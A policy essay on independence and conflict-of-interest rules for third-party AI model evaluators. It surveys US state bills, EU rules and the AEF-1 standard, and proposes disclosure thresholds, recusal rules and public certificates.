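Evidence from accounting suggests that signed certifications alone are not enough. In January 2000, the SEC reported the results of a review it had ordered at PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the largest accounting firms. Of the firm's 2,698 American partners, 1,301 had admitted to at least one breach of the independence rules, and random tests found that 77.5% of partners had failed to report at least one breach. These partners were professional auditors who knew that their regulator was watching, so researchers at a small AI nonprofit with no compliance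 department would probably do no better without checks.

The developer could easily do part of the checking, because it has records of whom it has paid, employed and given shares. An overseer could require it to compare the evaluator's list with those records and report any mismatch. The records won't show shares that a researcher bought on the stock market or a spouse's job at a rival company. To check for these, the overseer would need to ask a random sample of signatories for proof, such as brokerage statements.

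The simplest penalty for a false certificate is a fine or a lawsuit. The law on evaluators' liability is unsettled even for honest work. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, warns that evaluators face open-ended liability if a system they have passed later causes harm, which discourages new evaluators from entering the field. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make licensed evaluators immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That exception would probably cover a knowingly false certificate but not an honest omission. This is a reasonable limit on damages, but an overseer should still be able to impose milder penalties for carelessness.

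Losing a licence would hurt a specialist evaluator much more than a consultancy that earns most of its money elsewhere. An overseer might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only three or four organisations could do the work. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a graded response, in which evaluators get a deadline to correct minor problems, while serious or repeated problems stop new assignments and lead to a review of the evaluator's status.

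The overseer could also void the assessment. Something similar happened in 2013, when the accounting firm KPMG discovered that a senior partner had passed inside information about clients to a friend. KPMG withdrew its audit reports on two of those clients, Herbalife and Skechers, for reasons unrelated to their accounts, and Herbalife had to hire another firm to re-audit three years. Such a penalty gives the client a strong reason to check its auditor's ties in advance.

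If a flawed independence certificate could void an assessment, a developer facing a damning report could look for a trivial omission in the certificate and demand that the whole report be thrown out. So only the overseer should be able to void an assessment, and the findings should stay public with a note about the evaluator's conflict of interest. The assessment would no longer count as proof of compliance, but the developer could not suppress the findings.

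### Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must have an outside party audit whether they comply with the law, including its requirement that they follow their own published safety frameworks. The first two state laws on the most capable models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not require an independent audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

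Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the result. The audit report must list the people involved, any conflicts of interest they have, and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts. The developer must then publish the report, with redactions for reasons such as security and trade secrets.

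The lead auditor's signature certifies the audit's results, not the auditor's independence. The act does not license auditors or provide for anyone to oversee them. Its penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to developers. It does not define "financial interest". Anthropic's investment in Goodfire would clearly rule Goodfire out as Anthropic's auditor, but gifts from Anthropic's employees to Transluce probably would not count, since the employees are not the developer. The act also does not address past or future jobs.

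A larger gap is that the act sets no standard of independence for the evaluators who test models. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose how far they were involved. The developer could comply by having a laboratory it wholly owns run the tests and a close business partner review them, as long as its yearly compliance auditor was independent.

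### Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Senate has gone further than any other US legislative chamber towards a certificate of independence. Its text, *Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026), requires a yearly compliance audit and, separately, an independent evaluation of each large developer's models at least once every 120 days. Auditors and evaluators must have no "financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer and must reach their conclusions free from its control.

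Before accepting an engagement, the evaluator must certify in writing, to both the developer and the state's attorney general, that it meets these requirements. The certificate must cover its funding for the engagement, its other current or recent work for the developer, and any other facts that could reasonably be expected to bear on its independence. Like Rule 3526, this requires the evaluator to disclose facts as well as its conclusion, but here the facts also go to a public authority.

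The text states no penalty for a false certificate and does not assign anyone to check certificates. It does not require the evaluator to update the certificate if something changes during the work, and it sets no time limit for what counts as a "recent" job. An evaluator that signed a three-year contract could apparently certify once and then carry out nine or more evaluations. Nobody has to publish the certificate, although the evaluation report must list the conflicts of the people who worked on it.

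The requirement of no financial dependence is also in tension with another clause, which lets the developer pay market rates if no other funding exists. A nonprofit with one large client might honestly disagree with the attorney general about whether it was dependent.

The attorney general would have to publish standards for qualified evaluators and explore a licensing system, but would not have to create one. The plan is due within a year of the act taking effect, while evaluations could begin as early as 1 January 2027. Evaluators might therefore be certifying their independence for months before the attorney general publishes the standards they must meet to qualify.

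These provisions are not law, and the bill appears still to be in conference. State senator Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill* lists them among the amendments the Senate adopted. The Senate passed the whole package just after midnight on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). As of August, the House and the governor still had to agree to them (Ryan, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, 2026). New rules allow lawmakers to vote on compromises between the two chambers after the old July deadline (Healy, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, 2026), but there is no sign that they have voted on this one. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026) records no roll calls in either chamber that week.

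Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", Ryan reports. OpenAI would prefer other states to copy Illinois, and its head of state policy compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but not to hire outside evaluators. Developers can sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators for many assessments, unless they searched early and found none. The code describes independence only in general terms, as not depending on the developer or being controlled by it, and does not require a certificate or create a licence for evaluators.

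The act has stricter rules for people who work for the authorities. Members of the EU's scientific panel on AI must be independent of AI providers and publish a declaration of interests. The Commission may also appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, who must meet the same criteria of expertise and independence.

In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules for choosing these experts. According to Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the draft covered shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and contracts in the previous 12 months. The Commission only had to take these into account, and experts did not have to declare their conflicts. It is odd to require less of someone who tests a model than of someone who sits on an advisory panel. Uuk proposed public declarations and said the Commission should have to end the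 appointment of any expert who failed to disclose a material conflict.

### Congress and Anthropic's draft

The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026, contains the clearest federal proposal for licences. Kalkar and colleagues report that it would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. The Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft, would give most of the licensing to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

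Congress now has three main proposals, and none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before an advanced model's release. A lenient evaluator could then help a dangerous model reach the market, so an independence rule would matter more than under the Illinois law, where an audit cannot stop a release.

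The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. A criminal statute already bars federal employees from working on matters in which they, their spouses or their minor children have a financial interest. If these evaluators were ordinary federal employees, they would already be subject to much of what a certification regime would require. But the statute would not cover private evaluators whom developers continued to hire.

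Anthropic took the opposite approach in a draft bill that leaked in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Without licensing, new evaluators could enter freely and officials could not exclude critics. But the government also could not revoke an evaluator's licence for making a false statement, so deterrence would depend on other penalties. Anthropic's own policy against equity and financial dependence is a better standard than the Illinois one, but Anthropic can change it as long as it is only company policy.

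### Verification organisations and an auditor of auditors

Several of these bills use the term "independent verification organisation" (IVO) for a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety or reliability. The government would set the goals and approve the organisations, which would do the technical work. Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five IVOs, and Virginia is studying whether they would be useful.

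Kalkar and colleagues give the most detailed account of how to oversee such organisations. One body would decide who qualifies and keep checking them. It would inspect a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes ones and ones that had drawn credible complaints. It would not carry out evaluations itself, because it would then be judging its own competitors. Approval would cover particular kinds of work, so an expert on classroom software could not automatically assess hacking skills. A separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, similar to the clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists has proposed.

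The same arrangement would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in a difficult position under the Great American AI Act, because the Center would license organisations that do work similar to its own. Two of the paper's four authors work for Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems, so they have a stake in a larger market for evaluation. They still write that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify AI evaluators exist yet.

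*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit, so that it could move as quickly as a private organisation, but the government would have final approval of its standards. It could hold auditors to account by, for example, revoking their accreditation. Evaluators and others in the field would also set up a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for particular specialities.

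The proposed safeguards for independence include compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms to stop developers from seeking out lenient auditors, and cooling-off periods. The proposal has wide support among specialists, but many of its authors work for organisations that it would oversee, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Their experience is a good reason to listen to them about how audits work, but letting them control the accreditation programme would be risky because established evaluators could write entry requirements that suited themselves.

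A private accreditor could start sooner than a government one because it needs no new law. But it couldn't force a developer to use accredited evaluators or make an evaluator hand over bank records. Those powers have to come from a statute or from contracts that every developer signs.

### Whether licensing is worth its costs

The main argument for licensing is that outsiders can't judge evaluators. Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients cannot tell which firms are legitimate, and that an impressive online profile is little evidence that someone has done the work. Licensing also stops a developer from choosing whichever evaluator has the weakest conflict-of-interest rules. And it means an evaluator could lose its license over any job, even one where the developer would welcome a lenient report.

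The most immediate objection is that too few people are qualified. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool as small and overlapping heavily with the staff of leading AI companies. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, for example, lists 18 writers and advisers, of whom one has since moved to Anthropic and another to OpenAI. Strict rules could leave a developer with nobody eligible to evaluate it, and the likely result would be a waiver.

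Licensing can still begin before the pool of evaluators grows if the first rules bar people only from evaluating developers they have ties to. Uuk goes further and would admit people straight from industry until August 2028, with stricter limits on past ties after that. Kalkar and colleagues would let specialists work together under one accountable organisation. These are good ways to deal with the shortage of evaluators, but they do little about evaluators and developers sharing the same outlook. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group that Kalkar and colleagues cite, worries about an ideological "monoculture" of evaluators and developers, and licensing the same few people would give that monoculture official approval.

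Licences could also favour large consultancies, which have compliance departments and can spread the cost of an application over many clients. The Digital Services Act does not require auditors to hold a licence, yet the four largest accounting firms carried out most of the first audits under Article 37, though a small specialist, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia. An AI regime with heavy paperwork would probably also shift work towards large firms, which hope to sell other services to developers or their customers.

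Requirements that vary with an evaluator's size would help small evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues would accept written procedures and conflict declarations from a small evaluator in place of a compliance team, and the Massachusetts text requires the attorney general to fund new organisations. A ban on selling other services to the same developer would also affect consultancies more than METR. The cost of entry would still rise somewhat, but a short certificate about money, jobs and shares costs little compared with evaluating a model. Lawmakers could require it before they attempt to license technical competence.

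Political control is harder to guard against. An official who can grant a licence can refuse one to an evaluator whose politics or findings are unwelcome, and some in the White House already regard safety groups with suspicion. An evaluator that feared for its licence might write a lenient report on a developer the government favoured, even if it was formally independent of that developer.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest insulating the oversight body from political shifts, possibly by placing it outside government, citing the private nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees. The PCAOB is also formally a private nonprofit, but the SEC appoints its board. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chair in 2021, and the next one left in 2025 at the request of a new SEC chair. Published criteria, written reasons for every refusal and a right of appeal to a court would protect evaluators better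 than nonprofit status would. These safeguards wouldn't stop an administration from appointing a friendly board, so there is good reason to let unlicensed evaluators keep testing models and publishing their findings, even if their work has no legal force.

The remaining objection is that certification will become box-ticking. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people, and cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules bar auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer. But *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found that only 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit report. The law left employers so much discretion over whether it applied to them that the auditors' independence hardly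 mattered.

The usual remedy for box-ticking is to inspect real evaluations, as the PCAOB inspects real audits, and both Kalkar and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues want a body that can do this. A fairly mechanical form does little harm for the certificate itself, since it asks yes-or-no questions such as whether a researcher owns shares in a developer. The risk is that readers will take a licence as proof of good work. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the US government officially recognised credit rating agencies, and investors trusted their top ratings on securities backed by risky mortgages, while the banks that issued those securities chose and paid the agencies.

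## What an evaluator would have to disclose

Before an evaluator can certify that its ties to a developer stay within set limits, someone has to list the ties that count. For each one, lawmakers or an overseer would have to set a threshold for how large the tie must be to matter and a look-back period for how far into the past it still counts. They would also have to decide whose ties to include and what consequence each tie should have. Some ties need only be disclosed. Others should lead to recusal, meaning that the person stays out of that evaluation, and a few should bar the whole organisation from doing the work.

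AI evaluators already have a standard to start from. The AI Evaluator Forum issued it in December 2025 and calls it AEF-1.

### AEF-1 and the Forum's letter

AEF-1's full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The Forum's founding members include METR, Transluce, RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Evaluators largely wrote the standard for themselves. Its first author, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says METR staff contributed.

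The standard applies to one evaluation at a time. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and should ideally see its internals. The evaluator also needs enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented.

Three requirements deal with ties to the developer. Under section 2.2, the developer must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and section 2.4 requires it to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist turns the requirements into specific questions, such as whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Only the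 rule on control forbids a tie. An evaluator with almost any tie can meet the other two requirements if it has a policy and discloses the tie.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is stricter in places. It is an open letter published in September and signed by more than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executive of Transluce. The letter would bar frontier AI companies from owning or governing embedded evaluators, having "other significant commercial business" with them, or making any reward depend on the evaluators' findings. It cites AEF-1 as an example of terms that should become standard, and lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters.

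### Bak-Coleman's criticism

After Bak-Coleman published his first essay, on the network of ties around the Forum's members, people involved in the project pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. In a second essay, published on 3 December 2026, he complains that the standard runs to about 19 pages but takes no account of the large literature on conflicts of interest, and leaves gaps that medical journals closed long ago with a policy of about one page.

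Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented case. Andy co-founds an AI company with money from his father, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluator, which his father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

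The comparison of length is unfair, because AEF-1 also covers access, computing power and methods, which a journal's conflict policy doesn't. I also chose the phrase "specific prompt" carefully, because Section 2.4 does cover any relevant potential conflict, so Andy would breach the standard by keeping quiet about the job offer. But Andy also decides what is relevant. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* leaves less to individual judgment by having health researchers report financial interests relevant to their institutional responsibilities as a whole, not just those they think bear on a particular study. A specific question also makes an omission much easier to punish, because an overseer can more easily prove that a "no" was false than that someone should have thought to mention a sister.

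### Payments and free computing credits

The simplest disclosure threshold for payments is zero. Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital and research centre, requires its researchers to disclose equity, consulting fees and royalties "from the first dollar", though they only have to disclose travel paid for by an outside organisation once it reaches $5,000. The standard disclosure form for medical journals, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, also has no minimum. It covers the past 36 months for most ties and has no time limit for support for the work itself. An evaluator with a few dozen staff would receive so few payments from developers that it could list them all in an afternoon.

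An evaluator should have to disclose a fixed fee and should be banned from accepting a fee that depends on the result. The Forum, Illinois and the EU's Digital Services Act all rule out the second kind. If a developer pays Transluce for an evaluation, Transluce requires the developer to disclose the payment too, including when it uses the evaluation to satisfy a regulator. This rule is useful because many people will only see an evaluation as a paragraph in the developer's own publication.

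Free computing is harder to value. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic but received free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models, and used most of them to analyse data. METR says on its website that it uses the tokens companies provide for "evaluations, research, and engineering". An evaluator can't test the donor's own model without tokens, so tokens for that purpose are part of the access. Tokens for METR's other research and engineering save it money, so they work more like a grant.

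A disclosure form should have a line for each use of free credits, valued at the developer's list price. Transluce promises to disclose free credits in the research that uses them, but does not promise to state the amount. Its policy defines "funding" as donations and revenue, so credits aren't counted when it publishes the percentage of its funding that comes from developers and their staff each year.

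### Shares and options

An evaluator's staff could make a great deal of money from a developer's shares, and the existing rules are strictest about these holdings. Under AEF-1, evaluators should disclose direct equity, including any held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Anthropic goes further and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The proposal for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit.

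A rule that covers only lead auditors leaves out too many people. In an evaluation of a model's behaviour, a junior researcher may read hundreds of transcripts and decide which ones count as deception, and the lead may never see the others. The SEC bars everyone on an audit team, the people who supervise them, and their spouses and dependants from owning even one share in the company being audited. The same rule would suit AI evaluators. It would be a small burden, since anyone affected could sell the shares or evaluate a different developer. Former employees of a private company sometimes can't sell, and they would have to stay out of evaluations of that company until they could.

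Transluce as an organisation holds no equity in developers, but its recusal rule for staff sets no threshold for a "significant" financial interest. Its policy has a good definition of direct equity, which includes vehicles tied to one company's value and excludes diversified funds, but none of the policy's rules uses the term.

Options should count as shares, because their value depends even more strongly on the share price. For indirect stakes, it is enough to require disclosure above a fairly high value, perhaps $50,000. For example, Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, so a researcher with a great many Amazon shares would gain a little from good news about Claude. A long look-back period makes little sense for shares, since someone who has sold them has nothing left to gain, but the disclosure form could include sales in the previous year to show who sold just before signing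 it.

### Other business with the developer

An evaluator may also sell the developer software, advice or training. The Digital Services Act sets 12-month limits on such sales. The Forum's letter bars only "significant" business, without giving a figure or a period.

The letter is in tension with Transluce's policy, which allows it to take developers' money "in exchange for evaluation services or products". No conflict has arisen, because Transluce had no revenue from developers in 2025. But it makes Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave. If OpenAI became a major Docent customer, Transluce's own policy would allow it, but the terms that its chief executive signed in a personal capacity would not.

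A workable rule would require an evaluator to disclose every contract it had with the developer in the previous three years. It would bar the evaluator from testing anything it had helped to build, whatever it was paid. It would also bar the evaluation if the developer's other contracts made up more than a set share of the evaluator's income. A limit of five per cent would be strict, but easier to meet than a ban on all contracts, because a tiny contract for a few software licences would not disqualify the evaluator.

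### Present and past employment

AEF-1's employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman's strongest criticism is that the question has no look-back period. Every conflict-of-interest policy he has read includes one, and the journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman gives two examples. In the first, Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, which credits him under "Evaluations and infrastructure" in its *Frontier Risk Report*. That report assessed OpenAI among other companies, but its AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job. METR didn't answer the checklist falsely, since it has no question about past jobs. Cunningham didn't hide the move either, as Bak-Coleman learned of it from Cunningham's own website. But a reader of the report would have had to look up its contributors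 one by one to find out. Either journal's look-back period would have required the report itself to disclose the job.

Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used to persuade people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety document on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated how models, including GPT-4o, behave towards people with mental health problems. This is a weaker case because persuasion and mental health are different subjects, so he was probably not reviewing his own work, but he was evaluating a model whose safety document he had contributed to.

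Under Transluce's current policy, staff must report potential conflicts, and Transluce discloses relevant ones with its findings. Its recusal rule doesn't cover past jobs. The policy defines staff as employees, board members and contractors whom Transluce supervises directly, so an outside co-author might not have to report anything. Mayo Clinic's rule is better on this point because it can cover anyone responsible for the design, conduct or reporting of the research, whatever their title.

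Three years is a sensible look-back period for employment and consulting. It matches the medical form, and few people would struggle to remember their jobs from those years. Disclosure should be automatic. Cooling-off rules would determine whether a recent employee must also wait before evaluating a former employer, but the form can at least cover what the person still receives from or owes to that employer, such as shares, deferred pay or a duty not to criticise the company.

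### Job talks

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic came out shortly before the company's stock market listing. One of the evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman points out that the report's AEF-1 checklist nevertheless records "no" for simultaneous employment.

The answer was accurate, because a person in job talks does not yet work for the company. METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in the same report, in a list that is Bak-Coleman's source for them, even though the checklist had missed them. That was good practice, but the gap in AEF-1 matters because an evaluator with lower standards could have filled in the same checklist and left the talks out.

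Disclosure alone is not enough when an evaluator is negotiating for a job with the company, because the evaluator then has a direct personal reason to please it during the evaluation. The federal conflict-of-interest statute bars officials from matters that affect the finances of an organisation with which they are negotiating for a job. The international accountants' code expects firms to require audit staff to report such negotiations, and suggests taking those staff off the audit. The medical journals' form has no separate line for job negotiations, so copying it would miss Bak-Coleman's best example.

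Developers send recruiting messages to most people with the right skills, so an evaluator who ignores or declines one should only have to record it. An evaluator who replies with interest should tell their employer the same day and stop evaluating that developer until the talks have failed. If they take the job, a second person should review the work they had already done on that developer.

### Family and friends

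AEF-1 counts the shares of spouses, equivalent partners and dependants, but not those of other relatives, such as siblings, parents and adult children. The SEC applies the same limit to shares, but for jobs it also includes parents, siblings and adult children, so an accountant whose sister helps to prepare a company's accounts can't audit that company.

The same two circles, household and other relatives, would work for evaluators. Money in the household affects the evaluator directly, so a partner's shares or salary from the developer should lead to recusal. An evaluator whose brother works at the developer should disclose this, but should be recused only if the brother works on the model or safeguard under test. Developers employ thousands of people in a small profession, so a wider ban would exclude researchers whose relatives have unrelated jobs there, such as in sales.

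Transluce's policy counts the OpenAI Foundation as part of OpenAI, so an evaluator whose spouse sat on the foundation's board would have to consider whether that was a potential conflict. The husband of one investigator of the Hugging Face incident now sits on that board.

No disclosure form can define friendship precisely, but it could include factual questions, such as whether an evaluator has lived with or dated an employee of the developer in the past three years. METR has disclosed strong social ties only in general terms, so readers can't tell whether the lead evaluator shares a flat with the person whose work is under review or whether a few colleagues meet at parties.

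### Donors' stakes

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This is a gap, but the evaluator may not know what its donors own. A foundation can keep its investments private, and money may pass through an intermediary, as METR's grant from RAND did.

A form could require the evaluator to name any donor who provided more than 10% of its income in the past three years, and to ask whether that donor, or anyone who funds the donor, holds more than $1 million in any AI developer. The evaluator would report "yes", "no" or "declined to answer". A refusal would also be informative, and the evaluator would not have to investigate anyone. Losing a donor who gives less than 10% would hurt the organisation but rarely threaten it, although many small donors with the same kind of wealth could still matter. Transluce publishes the total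 share of its funding that comes from each developer's employees, which deals with that problem well, and a form should copy this practice.

Disclosure is the right consequence for now, since a ban would probably force some evaluators to close.

### Ties to competitors

Section 2.2 forbids control by the developer under evaluation but doesn't mention control by a rival. In principle, OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic, and AEF-1 would only require the evaluator to disclose any equity stake OpenAI held.

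Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which works at OpenAI and has received money from Anthropic. The example fits his argument only loosely. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic has kept its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from the work.

The Forum's letter partly closes this gap, perhaps by accident. It says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators, and the plural would also rule out ownership or governance by a developer's rival. It is unclear whether a minority investment counts as owning. For medical guidelines, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a tie to the maker of a competing product as relevant. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations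 the tie affects.

That rule would carry over quite well. An evaluator with a small investment from a rival could run tests and report the raw results, while someone else judged the overall risk. An investment that came with a board seat, or with more than about 5% of the evaluator's shares, should rule the evaluator out.

### Contract terms

A developer's rights to redact a report, control its publication or end the evaluator's access affect what the evaluator dares to write, even though they are not ties in the usual sense. They are easy to disclose because they are already in a contract.

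METR's disclosures are a good example. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state at the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review. They add that Anthropic made no redactions, and that METR changed some wording and improved some of its methods after Anthropic's comments but didn't change its conclusions. Sixteen days later, METR published its assessment of research at Anthropic under different terms, which allowed it to disclose the redactions. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Without these statements, readers wouldn't have known that the two reports were published under different terms.

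The Forum's letter would allow redaction only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. An evaluator could state in its certificate whether its contract kept to those limits. An assessment should not count in law if the developer can veto its publication, since the developer could suppress unfavourable assessments and submit the rest.

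A form should also state how much notice the developer must give before ending access and whether the two sides are discussing another engagement. Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 cannot address how developers can use the prospect of future access to influence current evaluations. He is largely right, and a stricter form couldn't remove that pressure either, but it could show readers whether the evaluator was guaranteed another year of access or only a week.

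### A certificate for an invented evaluator

Suppose a nonprofit called Larkfield has eight staff and is about to evaluate a model from a developer called Corvane. The director has no ties to the company, and the operations manager owns only a diversified fund. The other six each have one tie. Larkfield itself also depends on a large donor and on Corvane's goodwill.

The table compares the specific questions that AEF-1 is known to contain with a stricter form along the lines above.

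| Tie | AEF-1 | Stricter form |
|---|---|---|
| The lead evaluator left Corvane 14 months ago and has sold all shares | No specific question | Disclose; may take part but not lead |
| A researcher is in job talks with Corvane | No specific question | Recuse until the talks have failed |
| A researcher's wife owns $60,000 of Corvane shares | Disclose | Recuse until she sells |
| A researcher's brother works in sales at Corvane | No specific question | Disclose |
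| An engineer advised Corvane two years ago on a safeguard now under test | No specific question | Disclose; recuse from testing that safeguard |
| An engineer works one day a week for a rival developer | Disclose | Recuse |
| A foundation whose founder holds Corvane shares gives 40% of Larkfield's income | No specific question | Disclose |
| Corvane provides $300,000 of free credits | Disclose if a potential conflict | Disclose, with the value and use |
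| Corvane can end access with a week's notice | No specific question | Disclose |

AEF-1 allows all eight people to work on the evaluation, and its specific questions require disclosure of two of the six personal ties. A conscientious director would disclose the other four under the general duty in section 2.4, and probably under Larkfield's own conflict policy too. If the director carelessly left them out, the report could answer every specific question truthfully and still look nearly free of conflicts.

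The stricter form reveals everything in the table but leaves Larkfield short of people. Three of the eight can't take part, the lead evaluator can't lead, and one engineer can't work on a safeguard. The director would probably have to run the evaluation. Some of this is easy to fix, because the researcher's wife can sell her shares and the job talks will end. But if Corvane needed an evaluation within a fortnight, Larkfield might have to turn the work down.

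A strict form can therefore be harsh on small evaluators even though it takes little time to fill in. The conflict policy of Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) offers a way to soften it. Staff who investigated grants disclosed their ties, and the legal team then chose a response, such as telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or requiring recusal. The choice depended partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer was available. An overseer could choose among the same responses for moderate conflicts, such as the lead evaluator's previous job. It should remain strict about shares and talks about future jobs, because a shortage of staff doesn't reduce the incentives they create.

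### What to publish and what to keep with the regulator

Everything about the organisation should be public, including its contracts with developers, free credits, large donors, investors and redaction terms. Readers need this information to judge the evaluator's report, and it reveals little about anyone's private life. If a donor insists on anonymity, the evaluator could give the name to the regulator and tell the public only what share of its income the donor provides and whether the donor holds AI stocks.

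Staff have a stronger claim to privacy, because a full disclosure form might reveal a researcher's savings, a relationship or an unsuccessful job application. US rules for federally funded health research offer a compromise. Institutions must make senior researchers' financial conflicts available to the public, including the researcher's name and role, the company and the kind of interest, but can give the interest's value as a range. Within the federal government, senior officials file public financial reports, while many junior ones file confidential reports that ethics officers review.

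European law may require regulators to publish less. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law under which declarations of interests by people who ran publicly funded bodies were published online. The court ruled against publishing named information about their partners where not strictly necessary, partly because a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. A regulator could still collect the names and replace them with "a member of the household" in the public version.

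An evaluator's public certificate could identify the lead evaluator and the directors by name, and everyone else by role. Readers can weigh the fact that one evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic without knowing who it was. But they need to know what that person worked on and whether anyone checked the work, so the certificate should include both.

Leaving out names gives little protection in a team of eight. Anyone who knew Larkfield could work out whose brother was at Corvane, and a journalist could probably do so in an hour. The public version could instead give totals, such as "one of the eight staff has a relative at the developer, in a non-technical role", while the regulator kept the individual forms. Where a tie leads to recusal, the public needs even less detail, because the person had no part in the findings. The regulator would still need the name to check that the person had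 stayed out of the evaluation.

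## What disclosure achieves and where it fails

Almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency*. Disclosure is cheap and excludes nobody from evaluating, but listing a tie doesn't remove it. It could still make evaluations more trustworthy in three ways. Readers might discount a report by an evaluator with ties to the developer, evaluators might avoid ties they would have to reveal, and overseers might learn which evaluations to inspect.

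### Whether readers discount enough

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on the first of these. It involved 147 students and six jars of coins, each worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Some students were advisers, who examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. The others were estimators, who read one adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and gave their own estimate. The experimenters always paid estimators for accuracy.

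They paid one group of advisers for the estimators' accuracy too. A second group earned more if the estimators guessed too high, and the estimators didn't know this. A third group had the same incentive to mislead, but a note in large bold type under each suggestion told the estimator about it. Advisers also recorded their own best guesses, with a reward for accuracy, so the experimenters could measure how much each one exaggerated. Cain gives the results in his doctoral dissertation:

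| Average per jar | Advisers paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Exaggeration above adviser's own guess | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
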